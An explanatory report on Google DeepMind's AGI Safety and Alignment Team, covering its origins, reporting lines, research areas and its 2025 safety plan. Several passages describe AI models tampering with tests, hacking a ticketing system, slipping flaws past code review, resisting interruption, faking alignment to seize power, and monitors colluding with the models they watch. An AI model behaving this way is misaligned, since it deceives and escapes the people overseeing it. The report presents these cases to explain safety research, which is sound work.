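# Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team: Structure, Research and Place in Google

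## What is Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, and where does it sit?

The AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT) is a research group at Google DeepMind (GDM), the AI laboratory that Google formed in April 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain. GDM builds Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and the AI features in its search engine. ASAT, led by Rohin Shah, works on technical ways to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including existential risks, meaning outcomes that would kill off humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes ASAT as the main group at GDM working directly on existential risks by technical means. Many other people at Google work on AI safety more broadly, for example by writing policy or keeping today's Gemini from giving harmful answers.

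### How models go wrong

A frontier model, such as Google's Gemini, is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Developers train such a model in stages by adjusting the billions of internal numbers of a neural network. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and picks up a great deal of knowledge in the process. It can then continue almost any document, but it doesn't reliably answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous requests. Developers shape the model's behavior in post-training. They show it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted toward whatever scored well.

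The score is a stand-in for what the developers want. Suppose they reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. The model may learn to write good programs or to tamper with the tests, since both earn the reward. A model that pursues aims its developers did not intend is misaligned. In misuse, by contrast, a person sets out to do harm, such as breaking into a computer network, and the model competently helps.

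*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), ASAT's strategy paper, identifies four areas of risk and deals mainly with two of them, misuse and misalignment. The other two are mistakes by a model and structural risks, which arise between many people and systems with no one party at fault. The paper proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to build an aligned model through better training and better supervision of that training. The second is to monitor the model and limit its access, so that even a misaligned model does little damage. Much of ASAT's research belongs to one line or the other.

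Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed test, but people mostly use the term for a system that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as a person can. Farquhar and Shah (2026) write in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that ASAT typically prepares for a system of roughly human "raw intelligence" that greatly speeds up progress through the other advantages of machines, such as working fast. They distinguish this from superintelligence. In an August 2026 advertisement for ASAT engineers, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), Google gave the team's aim as reducing risk from AGI "and eventually Artificial Superintelligence".

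### The team and the organization around it

In 2024 the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT) was one of three teams in the AI Safety and Alignment organization, alongside Gemini Safety and Voices of All in Alignment. Anca Dragan, a computer scientist on leave from the University of California, Berkeley, led the organization, which was part of Google DeepMind, a Google subsidiary.

The AGI Safety and Alignment team is easy to confuse with its parent, AI Safety and Alignment, because their names differ by one letter and Dragan was in the leadership of both. The AGI team is smaller and concentrates on severe harms from more advanced systems, while the parent also covers the safety of the current Gemini. The "AI safety team" in DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) is a third group, the AI responsibility team, whose roughly 90 people Google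 was moving out of GDM into its global affairs organization.

Gemini Safety looks after the models that people are using now. GDM recruited for it and for ASAT in a single advertisement with a March 2025 deadline, Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety / AGI Safety & Alignment*, so one can compare the two teams' work directly. The Gemini Safety posts covered four kinds of work:

- Pretraining, where researchers would look for ways to make Gemini safer early on, for instance by weighting data differently or adding synthetic data.
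- Text output, which meant post-training the core model to be both safe and helpful, and adapting it to uses such as search.
- Red teaming, which means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses. Researchers would use GDM's strongest models to generate attacks automatically, and would harden Gemini against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules.
- Image and video generation, including the design of classifiers that work outside the model as an extra safeguard.

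The ASAT posts were mostly about models that did not exist yet. GDM wanted people to design tests for dangerous capabilities, particularly the ability to automate AI research. It wanted safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe. It also wanted control evaluations, in which a red team assumes that a model is already working against its developers and conservatively estimates how much harm it could do. Little of this work would make the next release of Gemini harder to jailbreak. People in one ASAT role, however, would apply findings about the internal workings of models in Gemini's post-training.

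Shah said in 2024 that there was no sharp line between ASAT and Gemini Safety. Most Gemini Safety projects, and several in ASAT, aimed at safety practices that researchers could test immediately. Shah still defended the division of labour, arguing that most of the work needed to make a current product safe has little bearing on the problems ASAT studies, especially misalignment. Shah guessed that a team doing only the practical work would make research progress about ten times more slowly.

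By 2026 the gap had narrowed from both sides. In June, Google advertised for a scientist to rethink safety training for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools (*Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*, 2026). Google reasoned that filtering outputs and training refusals suit single exchanges but are not enough for systems that plan and act over long stretches. The scientist would work with the AGI Safety team to turn alignment research into practical training. ASAT had long avoided Gemini's day-to-day priorities, partly because they seemed poor analogies for future risks. Shah and Farquhar report that it now runs a research area, Deep Alignment, that works closely with the Gemini teams on current models. They still describe ASAT as focused on more severe harms from more advanced AI than the rest of GDM, but a present-day agent that sabotages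 its task would now plausibly concern both teams.

Voices of All in Alignment developed alignment techniques for a plurality of values and viewpoints, which was not the main focus of either sister team. People disagree about what a good answer is, especially on moral and political questions. Ordinary post-training tends to reduce many people's judgements to one score, which can erase minority views. ASAT mostly studies whether developers can get a very capable model to pursue the aims they intend, while Voices of All started from the question of whose aims and values those should be. Google did not mention the group in its June and August 2026 advertisements for the other two teams, and it is unclear whether the group continues under that name.

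### Who leads, and who reports to whom

In August 2024 and early 2025, ASAT's leaders were Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was the executive sponsor, meaning he backed the team without running it day to day. Dafoe also had a team working on AI governance. All five co-wrote the April 2025 strategy paper.

The picture for late 2026 is patchier, and the evidence for each post has a different date.

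| Level | Leader | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Sundar Pichai | August 2026 |
| GDM | Koray Kavukcuoglu | August 2026 |
| AI Safety and Alignment organization | Anca Dragan | 2025, plus an undated page |
| ASAT | Rohin Shah | July 2026 |

Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu would run GDM and report to Pichai. Demis Hassabis, who had previously led the laboratory, became its chair.

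Robert Wiblin introduced Shah as head of AGI Safety and Alignment at GDM in a December 2025 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, and Farquhar and Shah wrote in a July 2026 hiring post that Shah leads the team. They name no other leader, but this isn't evidence that Dragan, Dafoe, Orr or Legg has left, since there is little reason to list a management chain in a hiring post.

Dragan may well still hold the post, though the dated evidence stops in 2025. In a biography on the conference-video site Underline, which carries a 2025 copyright line, she writes that she leads "a collection of teams" responsible both for current Gemini models and for preparing for more capable ones. An undated speaker page from the research organization FAR.AI lists her as Director, AI Safety and Alignment. The evidence of roles in ASAT for Dafoe, Orr and Legg is older, from early 2025.

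In early 2026, Google DeepMind advertised for a *Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety*, with a deadline of 6 March 2026, for a team called "Post-Training & Alignment". The duties ranged from delivering safety training data to managing a portfolio of AGI safety research. The team consists of technical programme managers, who run schedules and reviews and clear obstacles for researchers but may not manage them. The advertisement asked for someone who could bring groups into agreement "without relying on direct authority". The team's name and the breadth of the role therefore do not necessarily mean that Google has merged safety into post-training.

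Three months later, Google advertised for a senior Gemini Safety scientist, placing the role in Gemini Safety, which it said "partners closely" with the AGI Safety team and the Gemini post-training organization. That wording suggests three separate groups. Taken together, the two advertisements most likely mean that safety and post-training share programme managers while the researchers keep their own teams. They do not show whether the heads of those teams ultimately report to the same person.

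### Size

ASAT is small. In 2024 Shah estimated that it had 30 to 50 people, depending on where the boundary is drawn, not counting colleagues who worked on present-day safety or robustness to attacks. The team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to August, nearly doubling in about twenty months. Shah called the boundary used for these growth figures arbitrary but expected others to give similar results. For comparison, the AI responsibility team that Google was moving in August 2026 had around 90 people.

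No newer count seems to be public. According to Wiblin's summary of the December 2025 interview, GDM was hiring less than Anthropic and OpenAI, though it had some open roles. By July 2026 ASAT was recruiting across all its research areas, with a preference for San Francisco or London. In August 2026 Google advertised for ASAT research engineers in San Francisco, Mountain View and New York. The team has probably grown since 2024, but there is no way to estimate by how much from this evidence.

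### Research areas in July 2026

In 2024 the team divided its work into two themes. AGI Alignment included subteams such as interpretability and oversight, and Frontier Safety covered Google's policy on severe risks and the tests for dangerous capabilities. Shah and Farquhar divide the work of the following two years into seven areas.

The research areas listed below may not match reporting lines, and people may work in several at once. Google's August 2026 advertisement divides the work differently in its description of ASAT's sub-teams. It groups research on keeping models' reasoning readable with debate, whereas Shah and Farquhar group it with control. It also includes building AI tools to speed up safety research, which has no area of its own in the July summary, and leaves out causal research. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an entry in an independent catalogue of AI safety research,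 combines control and alignment evaluations under "Loss of Control", splits Frontier Safety into risk assessment and mitigations, and adds an engineering team that works on automating alignment research.

- Agent Control & Monitorability: keeping a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, useful to overseers, and building systems that monitor the AI agents Google uses internally.
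- Deep Alignment: working with the Gemini teams to put alignment methods into production models, with a preference for methods likely to carry over to future systems.
- Language Model Interpretability: explaining what models do, often from their internal computations, and using the results to make them safer. Neel Nanda leads this work.
- Amplified Oversight: helping a weaker supervisor judge the work of a stronger AI, chiefly through debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge.
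- Alignment Evaluations: testing whether a model tends to act against its developers' wishes, for example by sabotaging its task.
- Frontier Safety: assessing and reducing severe risks from Google's most capable models under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, work that many other Google teams now share.
- Causal Alignment: using theory and experiments to find out how much one can learn about an agent's beliefs and goals from its behaviour.

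## How did the safety teams of DeepMind and Google Brain come together?

Only DeepMind seems to have brought an AGI safety team to the merger of April 2023. Researchers at Google Brain, the deep-learning group inside Google's research division, co-wrote one of the field's founding papers in 2016. But Brain's best-known safety researchers soon left, and in late 2018 Google's AI division had no dedicated safety team. ASAT therefore grew mainly out of a group that DeepMind started in London in 2016. It is less certain how many people joined from Brain.

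### DeepMind's first safety group

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI, and Google bought it in 2014. Hassabis recalled in a memo published by Google DeepMind (2023) that in 2010 many people thought of general AI as far-fetched science fiction. Few people worried about its dangers, and Shah has described the AGI safety field of that year as basically two organizations, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

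Shah brings this up to answer the charge of safety-washing, that AI companies fund safety research to fend off regulation or to attract talent and money. Shah argues that DeepMind's founders cared about safety when being publicly linked to it would have hurt their prospects. This is decent evidence about the founders in 2010 but weak evidence about Google, which bought DeepMind four years later. By the time DeepMind was hiring safety specialists, the subject had prominent supporters, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who were advising the Future of Life Institute, a Boston organization concerned with existential risk.

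Viktoriya Krakovna, one of that institute's founders, became an early member of DeepMind's safety group. Business Insider reported that DeepMind had hired Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega, but could not establish when the group had begun. Shah dates it to 2016. Krakovna had a doctorate in statistics from Harvard and had worked as an engineer at Google. Ortega had a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge, and Leike was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute. Leike wanted to know how to design or learn a good objective, the score a system tries to maximize, and regarded this as a separate problem from making systems more capable.

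In June 2016 DeepMind's Laurent Orseau described "safely interruptible" agents, work that Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of DeepMind* records under the nickname "big red button". When a robot learns from rewards and a person keeps stopping it halfway through a job, it gets less reward and may learn to dodge the person or block its off switch. The remedy is to have the agent learn as though the interruptions would not happen again, so that it does not learn to resist them. This is a mathematical guarantee about certain learning methods, and it would not restrain just any machine.

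A year later Leike and Legg worked with Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others on a joint DeepMind and OpenAI paper about learning from human preferences, which Leike discussed in a podcast interview, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. People watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior and picked the better clip in each pair. A second network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the agent's reward. This let people teach a goal that nobody knew how to write as a formula. Developers now use a later version of this method to post-train chatbots.

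80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a career guide by a Google Brain engineer, listed two relevant groups at DeepMind. Safe and Robust AI worked on verifying neural networks, which means proving that a network stays within given limits. The other group, Technical AGI Safety, led to ASAT. Leike left that group around the beginning of 2021, when, according to a commenter in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, he joined OpenAI to lead its alignment team.

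### Safety research at Google Brain

Brain's main contribution came in the same month as Orseau's. In June 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complained that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and presented five problems that researchers could study in existing machine learning systems:

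- Avoiding negative side effects: a cleaning robot should not knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Avoiding reward hacking: the robot should not cover a mess with something it cannot see through and collect the reward for a clean floor.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should learn what people want without asking them so often that it becomes a nuisance.
- Safe exploration: it may experiment with mopping strategies, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
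- Robustness to distributional shift: it should notice when it is somewhere very different from where it trained, since habits that work on a factory floor may be unsafe in an office.

Krakovna (2016), who had not yet joined DeepMind, called the paper a milestone in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, on the Future of Life Institute's website. Krakovna thought its problems mattered for both cleaning robots and far higher-stakes systems. Of those problems, reward hacking is still a central worry for ASAT, while scalable oversight has changed more. In Olah's version, a robot had to use human feedback sparingly because frequent requests would burden people. ASAT's amplified oversight deals with a harder case, in which asking the person more often would not help.

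Brain lost the people who had given it this early lead. Amodei, the paper's first author, was running OpenAI's safety team by January 2018, and Chris Olah moved to OpenAI later that year. Both left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and helped found Anthropic, now one of GDM's main rivals. According to 80,000 Hours, Google's AI division had no "AI Safety" team in November 2018, although people there worked on robustness, security, interpretability and learning from human feedback. Some of the junior researchers in these areas were motivated by long-term risks.

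Google also had an Ethical AI team. In *Google's Ethical AI team and AI Safety* (2021), a Google employee argued that such a team was the natural way for a future alignment method to reach the company's largest models. Its members could follow the research, would know how to apply it to Google's systems, and might have enough standing to stop a manager who wanted to ship immediately. By then, both of the team's leads, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had left. The employee considered both departures firings, though Google's position was that Gebru had resigned, and took them as a sign that the team lacked that standing. A Microsoft employee replied that ethics teams worry about AI making mistakes, while alignment researchers worry about AI being too good at pursuing the wrong objective. The Google employee thought these were fundamentally the same problem.

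Many people at Brain did work relevant to safety, but Brain apparently had no team whose job was to prepare for AGI. The clearest evidence for this is from 2018, so Brain could have formed such a team before the merger. If it did, Google's statements about the merger and ASAT members' later accounts of their origins contain little about it.

### Alignment and Scalable Alignment

DeepMind's Technical AGI Safety group, meanwhile, had grown, and by the spring of 2022 it included two London teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment. One member estimated that the two teams together had about 20 to 25 full-time staff, not counting a separate team for AGI strategy and governance. Roughly, Alignment came up with approaches and Scalable Alignment tried to make the most promising ones work on the strongest models.

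The Alignment team studied how to prevent an AI from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. Its researchers ran many small projects at once and often disagreed about which problems mattered. Anyone could start a project if they found enough collaborators and persuaded a manager that it would reduce existential risk about as well as the alternatives. The researchers used abstract arguments to judge whether a technique could still work on much more capable systems. This was quick but gave them less empirical feedback than large experiments would have.

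Their projects in 2022 included:

- building examples of systems that learn the wrong goal in training and pursue it competently in a new setting
- explaining "grokking", in which a network that has merely memorized its training data suddenly begins to handle new cases
- testing whether it helps to reward a model for its reasoning steps and not only for its final answer

Rohin Shah, who had joined DeepMind in late 2020, did much to explain the team's work in public, though it is less clear who formally headed it in 2022. A colleague grouped the team with people who consider alignment "fairly hard" and see a 10% to 50% chance of catastrophe.

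Geoffrey Irving led Scalable Alignment, which had fewer projects and worked mostly with large language models. It started with the usual method of pretraining a model and then fine-tuning it on human judgements. Human judges can miss subtle errors, a model can hide its reasons, and a model that reasons well on familiar cases can still fail on unfamiliar ones. The team wanted to help the judges, for example by having models criticize each other's answers, as in debate. It also wanted models' explanations to match their real reasoning, and red teams to search for failures that do not appear in normal use.

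Irving's team thought these measures would fail on their own. Even if judges had help, a model whose explanations were unfaithful could decide on an answer and invent a justification afterwards. Without help, judges could not read a faithful account of the model's full reasoning, which might run to terabytes. Even with both measures, rare failures would go unnoticed unless someone searched for them. The team was also recruiting cognitive scientists to run experiments with people, because judging depends partly on psychology.

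DeepMind's safety researchers already worked close to the company's main models before the merger. Scalable Alignment collaborated closely with the people who pretrained DeepMind's language models, and with its ethics and governance teams. The Alignment team spent more of its effort on persuading colleagues, and ran a two-hour workshop on AI alignment that more than 100 people attended.

### The merger of April 2023

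On April 20, 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that DeepMind and Brain would become a single unit under Hassabis. He argued in a published note that AI was advancing faster than ever and that one focused team, backed by Google's computing power, would speed up progress further. Hassabis told staff that the unit needed to work faster, collaborate more closely and simplify its decision-making. Both men promised to build AI safely and responsibly, but neither explained what that would mean in practice or mentioned a safety team.

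Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, reported for Bloomberg that Google merged the laboratories to avoid falling behind its competitors. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the network design underlying modern chatbots, but OpenAI had used it to build the hugely popular ChatGPT. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up quickly. The two laboratories had also been moving closer before the merger in April. In February, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had announced that it would count DeepMind among its corporate costs instead of its "Other Bets", the label for longer-term ventures.

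DeepMind's managers took the top positions in the new chain of command. Hassabis became chief executive of the merged laboratory. Zoubin Ghahramani, who had led Brain, joined its research leadership and reported to DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu would also lead a new Scientific Board to oversee the direction of research, and would choose its members together with Hassabis, Jeff Dean, Ghahramani and Legg. Dean, who had run Google's AI research, became chief scientist of both GDM and Google Research and reported to Pichai. Two people told Alba and Love that Dean would no longer oversee large teams.

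Google left its responsible AI work out of the merger. That work stayed in Google Research, under James Manyika.

### What the merger changed for safety research

Outsiders immediately noticed the silence about safety teams. In an April 2023 forum thread, *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*, one reader asked whether Google would sideline DeepMind's safety team or have it work on making chatbots polite.

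Neither happened to the AGI safety team, at least not wholesale. Shah describes ASAT as having evolved out of DeepMind's Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams and does not mention a team from Brain. Ordinary recruitment could account for all of the team's growth. At the growth rates Shah reported, a staff of 20 to 25 would have reached between 38 and 48 by August 2024, which is within Shah's estimate for that month. The calculation is rough, because different people may have drawn the team's boundaries differently. Some of the newcomers may well have come from Brain, but a whole Brain group could hardly have joined unless a similar number of DeepMind people had left the team.

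*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) summarizes the team's work from 2023 to mid-2024. Much of it continued research from 2022, including work on debate, grokking and agents' incentives. The team had hoped that explaining grokking would lead to better safety methods. Its explanation successfully predicted new effects but mostly did not lead to such methods, and by then the team had decided not to invest further in that kind of research.

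The largest change was that the safety team now had responsibilities across Google. Its members tested successive Gemini models for dangerous capabilities and led the writing of the Frontier Safety Framework, which had to suit a company that deploys language models in many products. Shah and colleagues were pleased that a small team had led this work at a firm of Google's size. The merger made this role easier because the same laboratory now built Google's main models and employed its AGI safety researchers. The merger probably wasn't the only cause, since OpenAI and Anthropic adopted similar policies in the same period.

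For at least one researcher from Brain, the merger went badly. Nicholas Carlini joined Brain in 2018 and studied how attackers can make machine learning systems fail or leak data. Carlini later moved to Anthropic, explaining in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that DeepMind's leadership did not support this kind of security and privacy research. Carlini wrote that getting approval to publish had become considerably harder, and that some papers had come out only because their author had pushed past the rules. The criticism did not extend to colleagues or immediate managers, and Carlini kept the details private.

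Carlini gave up a job over this, so his testimony is serious, but he is one person in a neighboring field. He also dated the decline to "the past several years", which may include time before the merger. ASAT's publications do not show a similar collapse. By Shah's rough count, GDM and Anthropic produced similar numbers of AGI safety papers in 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI produced fewer. Shah has an obvious interest in the comparison, and a count of papers leaves out any that a company prevented people from writing.

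### The organization of February 2024

Ten months after the merger, GDM put its safety work under one leader. WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024) reported that Anca Dragan, who had worked on safety at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, would lead the new unit. Waymo's cars had to predict and accommodate the people around them, so Dragan had experience with the safety of a product already on public roads, while DeepMind's older safety group had mostly studied systems that did not yet exist.

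The organization included a new team for AGI safety, which would work alongside Scalable Alignment in London. WinBuzzer interpreted the move as a response to policymakers' worries about misuse of generative AI and as competition for Superalignment, the team OpenAI had set up in 2023 to work out how to control superintelligent systems. DeepMind had hired Jan Leike, one of Superalignment's two leaders, for its own safety group seven years earlier.

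At the same time, Scalable Alignment was losing its leader, Irving, who the British government's AI Safety Institute announced in February was joining it (UKTN, 2024). In April Google moved its Responsible AI teams from Google Research to GDM (Reuters, *Google consolidates its DeepMind and Research teams amid AI push*, 2024), reversing Pichai's decision a year earlier to keep those teams separate from GDM.

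By August the arrangement had changed again. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan described a single AGI Safety and Alignment team, with a subteam for scalable oversight, and no longer listed Scalable Alignment as a separate team. It is unclear whether Google folded the new AGI safety team into the older ones or the reverse. Hiring had spread west from London, where DeepMind had offered all its alignment jobs in 2022. When ASAT recruited in early 2025, applicants for most posts could also choose San Francisco or Mountain View.

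## How does the team choose its projects and its people?

Members of ASAT mostly choose their own projects, but within the team's written plan. The plan is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 145-page paper that GDM published in April 2025. In July 2026, Farquhar and Shah wrote that its outline had barely changed.

### The risks in the plan

The plan concerns severe harm, which the team defines as incidents big enough to significantly harm humanity. The team sets no exact threshold and leaves that judgement to society. Human extinction clearly counts, but a fatal driverless car crash doesn't, because ordinary cars often have fatal crashes too.

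For lesser harms, the team would release a technology in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it. That approach fails if the first accident is a catastrophe. During the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by calculation before testing one. The team likewise wants to prepare for severe AI risks before an accident happens, although this means designing protections with little evidence about the systems they are meant for.

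"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" groups its four areas of risk by the kind of remedy they need, which depends largely on who, if anyone, means to do harm. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment, where the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Mistakes involve no adversary. For example, an AI that runs a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.

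The plan sets mistakes aside because the team expects them to be much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, since ordinary engineering practices such as testing and gradual release work well when there is no adversary. It sets structural risks aside because each needs its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that a single company cannot create.

The team's definition of misalignment uses the word "knowingly" broadly. A model need not be able to state its reason for a harmful output, as long as the reason lies somewhere in the model or its training, where researchers could in principle find it. A model that agrees with whatever opinion a user expresses is misaligned even if it cannot report this habit. If a model jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, that is a mistake rather than misalignment.

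The team traces misalignment to two sources. One is specification gaming, where the developers' instructions or rewards leave room for behavior they don't want. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that are already taken. The other is goal misgeneralization, where a model learns an unintended goal that happened to fit its training. If developers reward a coding model each time they deploy its code, for example, it may learn to write good code, or just to get code deployed. The developers may not notice the difference until they trust the model enough to supervise it less, when it could slip in a flaw that lets it deploy code without review.

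The team worries most about deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues a long-term goal it knows people don't want, behaves well under testing and deliberately takes power from people to reach that goal. This would require an imperfect reward, an unwanted long-term goal and the ability to plan. In 2025 the team thought that models would very likely become able to plan and that flawed rewards were hard to avoid. It was least sure whether models would develop unwanted long-term goals, and put the chances anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. It had seen models learn wrong goals, but not long-term ones.

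### What the plan assumes about AI progress

The plan's target is an AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The team makes five assumptions about how such a system will arrive:

- Developers will keep using today's general recipe, in which learning and search exploit ever more computing power and data.
- AI will not stop improving when it reaches the level of the best people.
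- The date is very uncertain, but 2030 is plausible.
- AI may speed up AI research, which would produce better AI and speed up research again.
- General abilities will not jump suddenly if the inputs, such as computing power and research effort, grow gradually.

These assumptions affect which projects the team chooses. Because powerful AI might come soon, the team prefers "anytime" methods, which developers can add to current training whenever they need to. Because it expects no sudden jumps in AI capability, it can prepare for the next few generations of models and put off work on the dangers specific to superintelligence.

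The argument about AI research feeding on itself has a simple mathematical form. Economists model progress in software as

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

where A is the efficiency of the software, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well extra effort pays off, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Now suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c. Better software then means more research effort, so I = cA, and the equation becomes

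dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β + 1)

When λ/β is greater than 1, the last exponent is also greater than 1 and growth is runaway, meaning faster than exponential. The best data come from computer chess, where researchers estimated λ/β at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In several other fields the typical estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The team concluded that runaway growth was plausible, which is about as much as these estimates support. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes growth look too fast, and any growth in the stock of computers, which makes it look too slow.

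The team's assumption that there will be no sudden jumps is compatible with runaway growth because the team measures progress against inputs rather than time. If millions of AI researchers did ten years of work in one, AI abilities could increase sharply within months and the assumption would still hold. People would have very little time to react, so the team expects to hand more and more safety work to AI as well.

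### Two lines of defence

The first line of defence is to train the model well. Developers need a way to judge whether an answer is good, even when they could not have produced it themselves. The plan's main idea is to use AI for this, for example through debate. Developers then train the model on the resulting judgements. They also search for unusual situations in which it still behaves badly, and train it on those.

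As a second line of defense, they assume that training has failed and treat the model like an employee who may be working for someone else. They give it only the permissions its task requires, run it in a closed environment and keep logs. A monitoring system that uses little compute checks everything the model does and passes suspicious cases to a more capable system that uses more.

The team expects that AI systems will eventually do most of the work of aligning their successors. An aligned model would try its best at this, but a misaligned model under tight control might do poor or subtly dishonest research that people would find hard to check, even if it did no severe harm. Control can therefore limit the damage from a misaligned model, but by the team's own account only good training gets its successors aligned.

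A developer also has to show in a safety case that its protections are good enough. For the models of early 2025, it could simply argue that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. The team warned that this argument might soon stop working. A developer could then argue that it would catch harmful actions in time, though it would have to show that an AI monitor was not colluding with the model it monitored. It could also base its case on how it trained the model or on an understanding of the model's inner workings, but the team considered the latter a long way off.

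### Objections to the plan

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reviewed the plan in *On Google's Safety Plan* (2025), praising Google for publishing it. Mowshowitz accepted most of the plan's assumptions but found the assumption about sudden jumps frightening. An AI's abilities can grow smoothly while their effects arrive all at once, because a strategy may be useless to the AI until it is good enough to carry it out. Mowshowitz wanted Google to decide in advance who could stop work after an unexpected leap, and what would happen next.

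The team had partly anticipated this. It called threshold effects the most compelling argument against its assumption, but pointed out that other technologies also have thresholds and rarely improve in huge jumps. It also found only a few tasks on which a larger model went straight from guessing to more than 90% correct, and its two examples involved roughly ten times more computing power. This is reasonable evidence about abilities but weaker evidence about consequences, which were Mowshowitz's main concern. In the December 2025 interview with Wiblin, Shah still expected to see problems coming, but granted some risk at the point where AI becomes powerful enough to take over.

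Mowshowitz was more pessimistic about the first line of defence. The team wants human judgements to be as good as if the judge understood all the AI's reasons and had unlimited time to think. Having two models criticize each other seems to fall far short of that standard, and some of a model's reasons may not fit into words at all. Even a perfect judge would only detect bad behavior, and developers would still have to train the model and hope it had become good rather than just learned to look good. The team, however, claims only that overseers can cope with an AI moderately more capable than they are, even if the method would fail with a superintelligence.

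Mowshowitz also proposed testing how well people who cannot program can judge computer code with an AI's help. Two months before the plan came out, ASAT had set itself the similar goal of showing that debate works on a realistic task with deliberately weak human or AI feedback. By July 2026 it had still not published most of its debate experiments. This part of the dispute, which concerns the method the first line depends on most, therefore remains open.

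Other critics had broader complaints. *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (Nolan, 2025) quoted Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who called the plan admirable but far from enough, because companies are closer to building superhuman AI than to knowing how to control it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit, objected that AGI is too vague a concept for scientific evaluation. A Google spokesperson replied that the plan works with more than one definition. That is a fair answer for the protections, since a monitor can catch sabotage whatever people call the model. It is a weaker answer for the 2030 forecast, which nobody can test without a definition of AGI.

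The team acknowledges that technical work is at most half of the solution. If only one company protects its models against misuse, attackers can switch to another company's. The team also agrees that slower research, such as mathematical proofs of safety, deserves investment. Mowshowitz thought Google was well placed to do that research and doubted that universities would do it.

### How a project starts

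Shah generally does not assign people to topics. In early 2025, Shah explained that team members could start a project if they convinced Shah that it could plausibly reduce risk and found enough colleagues to move it along at a reasonable pace. Frontier Safety, which has obligations under company policy, relied somewhat more on assigning people to tasks. DeepMind's Alignment team had worked in much the same way in 2022.

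Shah guessed that his own views determined about half of the team's priorities, through formal authority, persuasion and colleagues' deference, though he called the figure completely made up. Anyone may propose a project, but even this rough guess suggests that members don't choose their projects entirely on their own and that Shah's judgement weighs far more than anyone else's.

That judgement favours what Shah calls "roofshots" over moonshots, which need a research breakthrough. A roofshot is fairly obvious work that somebody has to anticipate and then do well. Shah expects a steady run of roofshots to achieve more than a moonshot, and sooner, because most fields progress that way.

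Shah also asks whether ASAT has a comparative advantage. A project should either produce something GDM will clearly want to use at some point, or need something only a leading laboratory has, such as huge computing power, access to the internals of the best models or confidential knowledge. Shah used to think the team should do whatever mattered most, since it could do most things better than other groups. He later decided that plenty of important work passed this test, and that little of the work that failed it was much more important.

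The probes that Google now uses against misuse of Gemini fit these criteria closely, though Shah has not described how the team decided to build them. If Gemini became able to help someone build a weapon, Google would need to notice dangerous requests. It could have a second language model read every conversation, but that would be expensive. A probe is a small classifier that reads numbers Gemini has already computed, so it adds little cost. That gives the project a believable way to reduce risk.

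The probe project is also a roofshot. Training a simple classifier was not a new idea, and much of the difficulty was fitting it into Google's systems. Shah and Farquhar call this a complex change because probes touch many parts of the infrastructure, and they say Google's safety framework led the company to start early. The project has both kinds of comparative advantage, since outsiders cannot read Gemini's internal numbers and Google needed the result for its own product. The interpretability researchers supplied the expertise, and Google put the probes into production.

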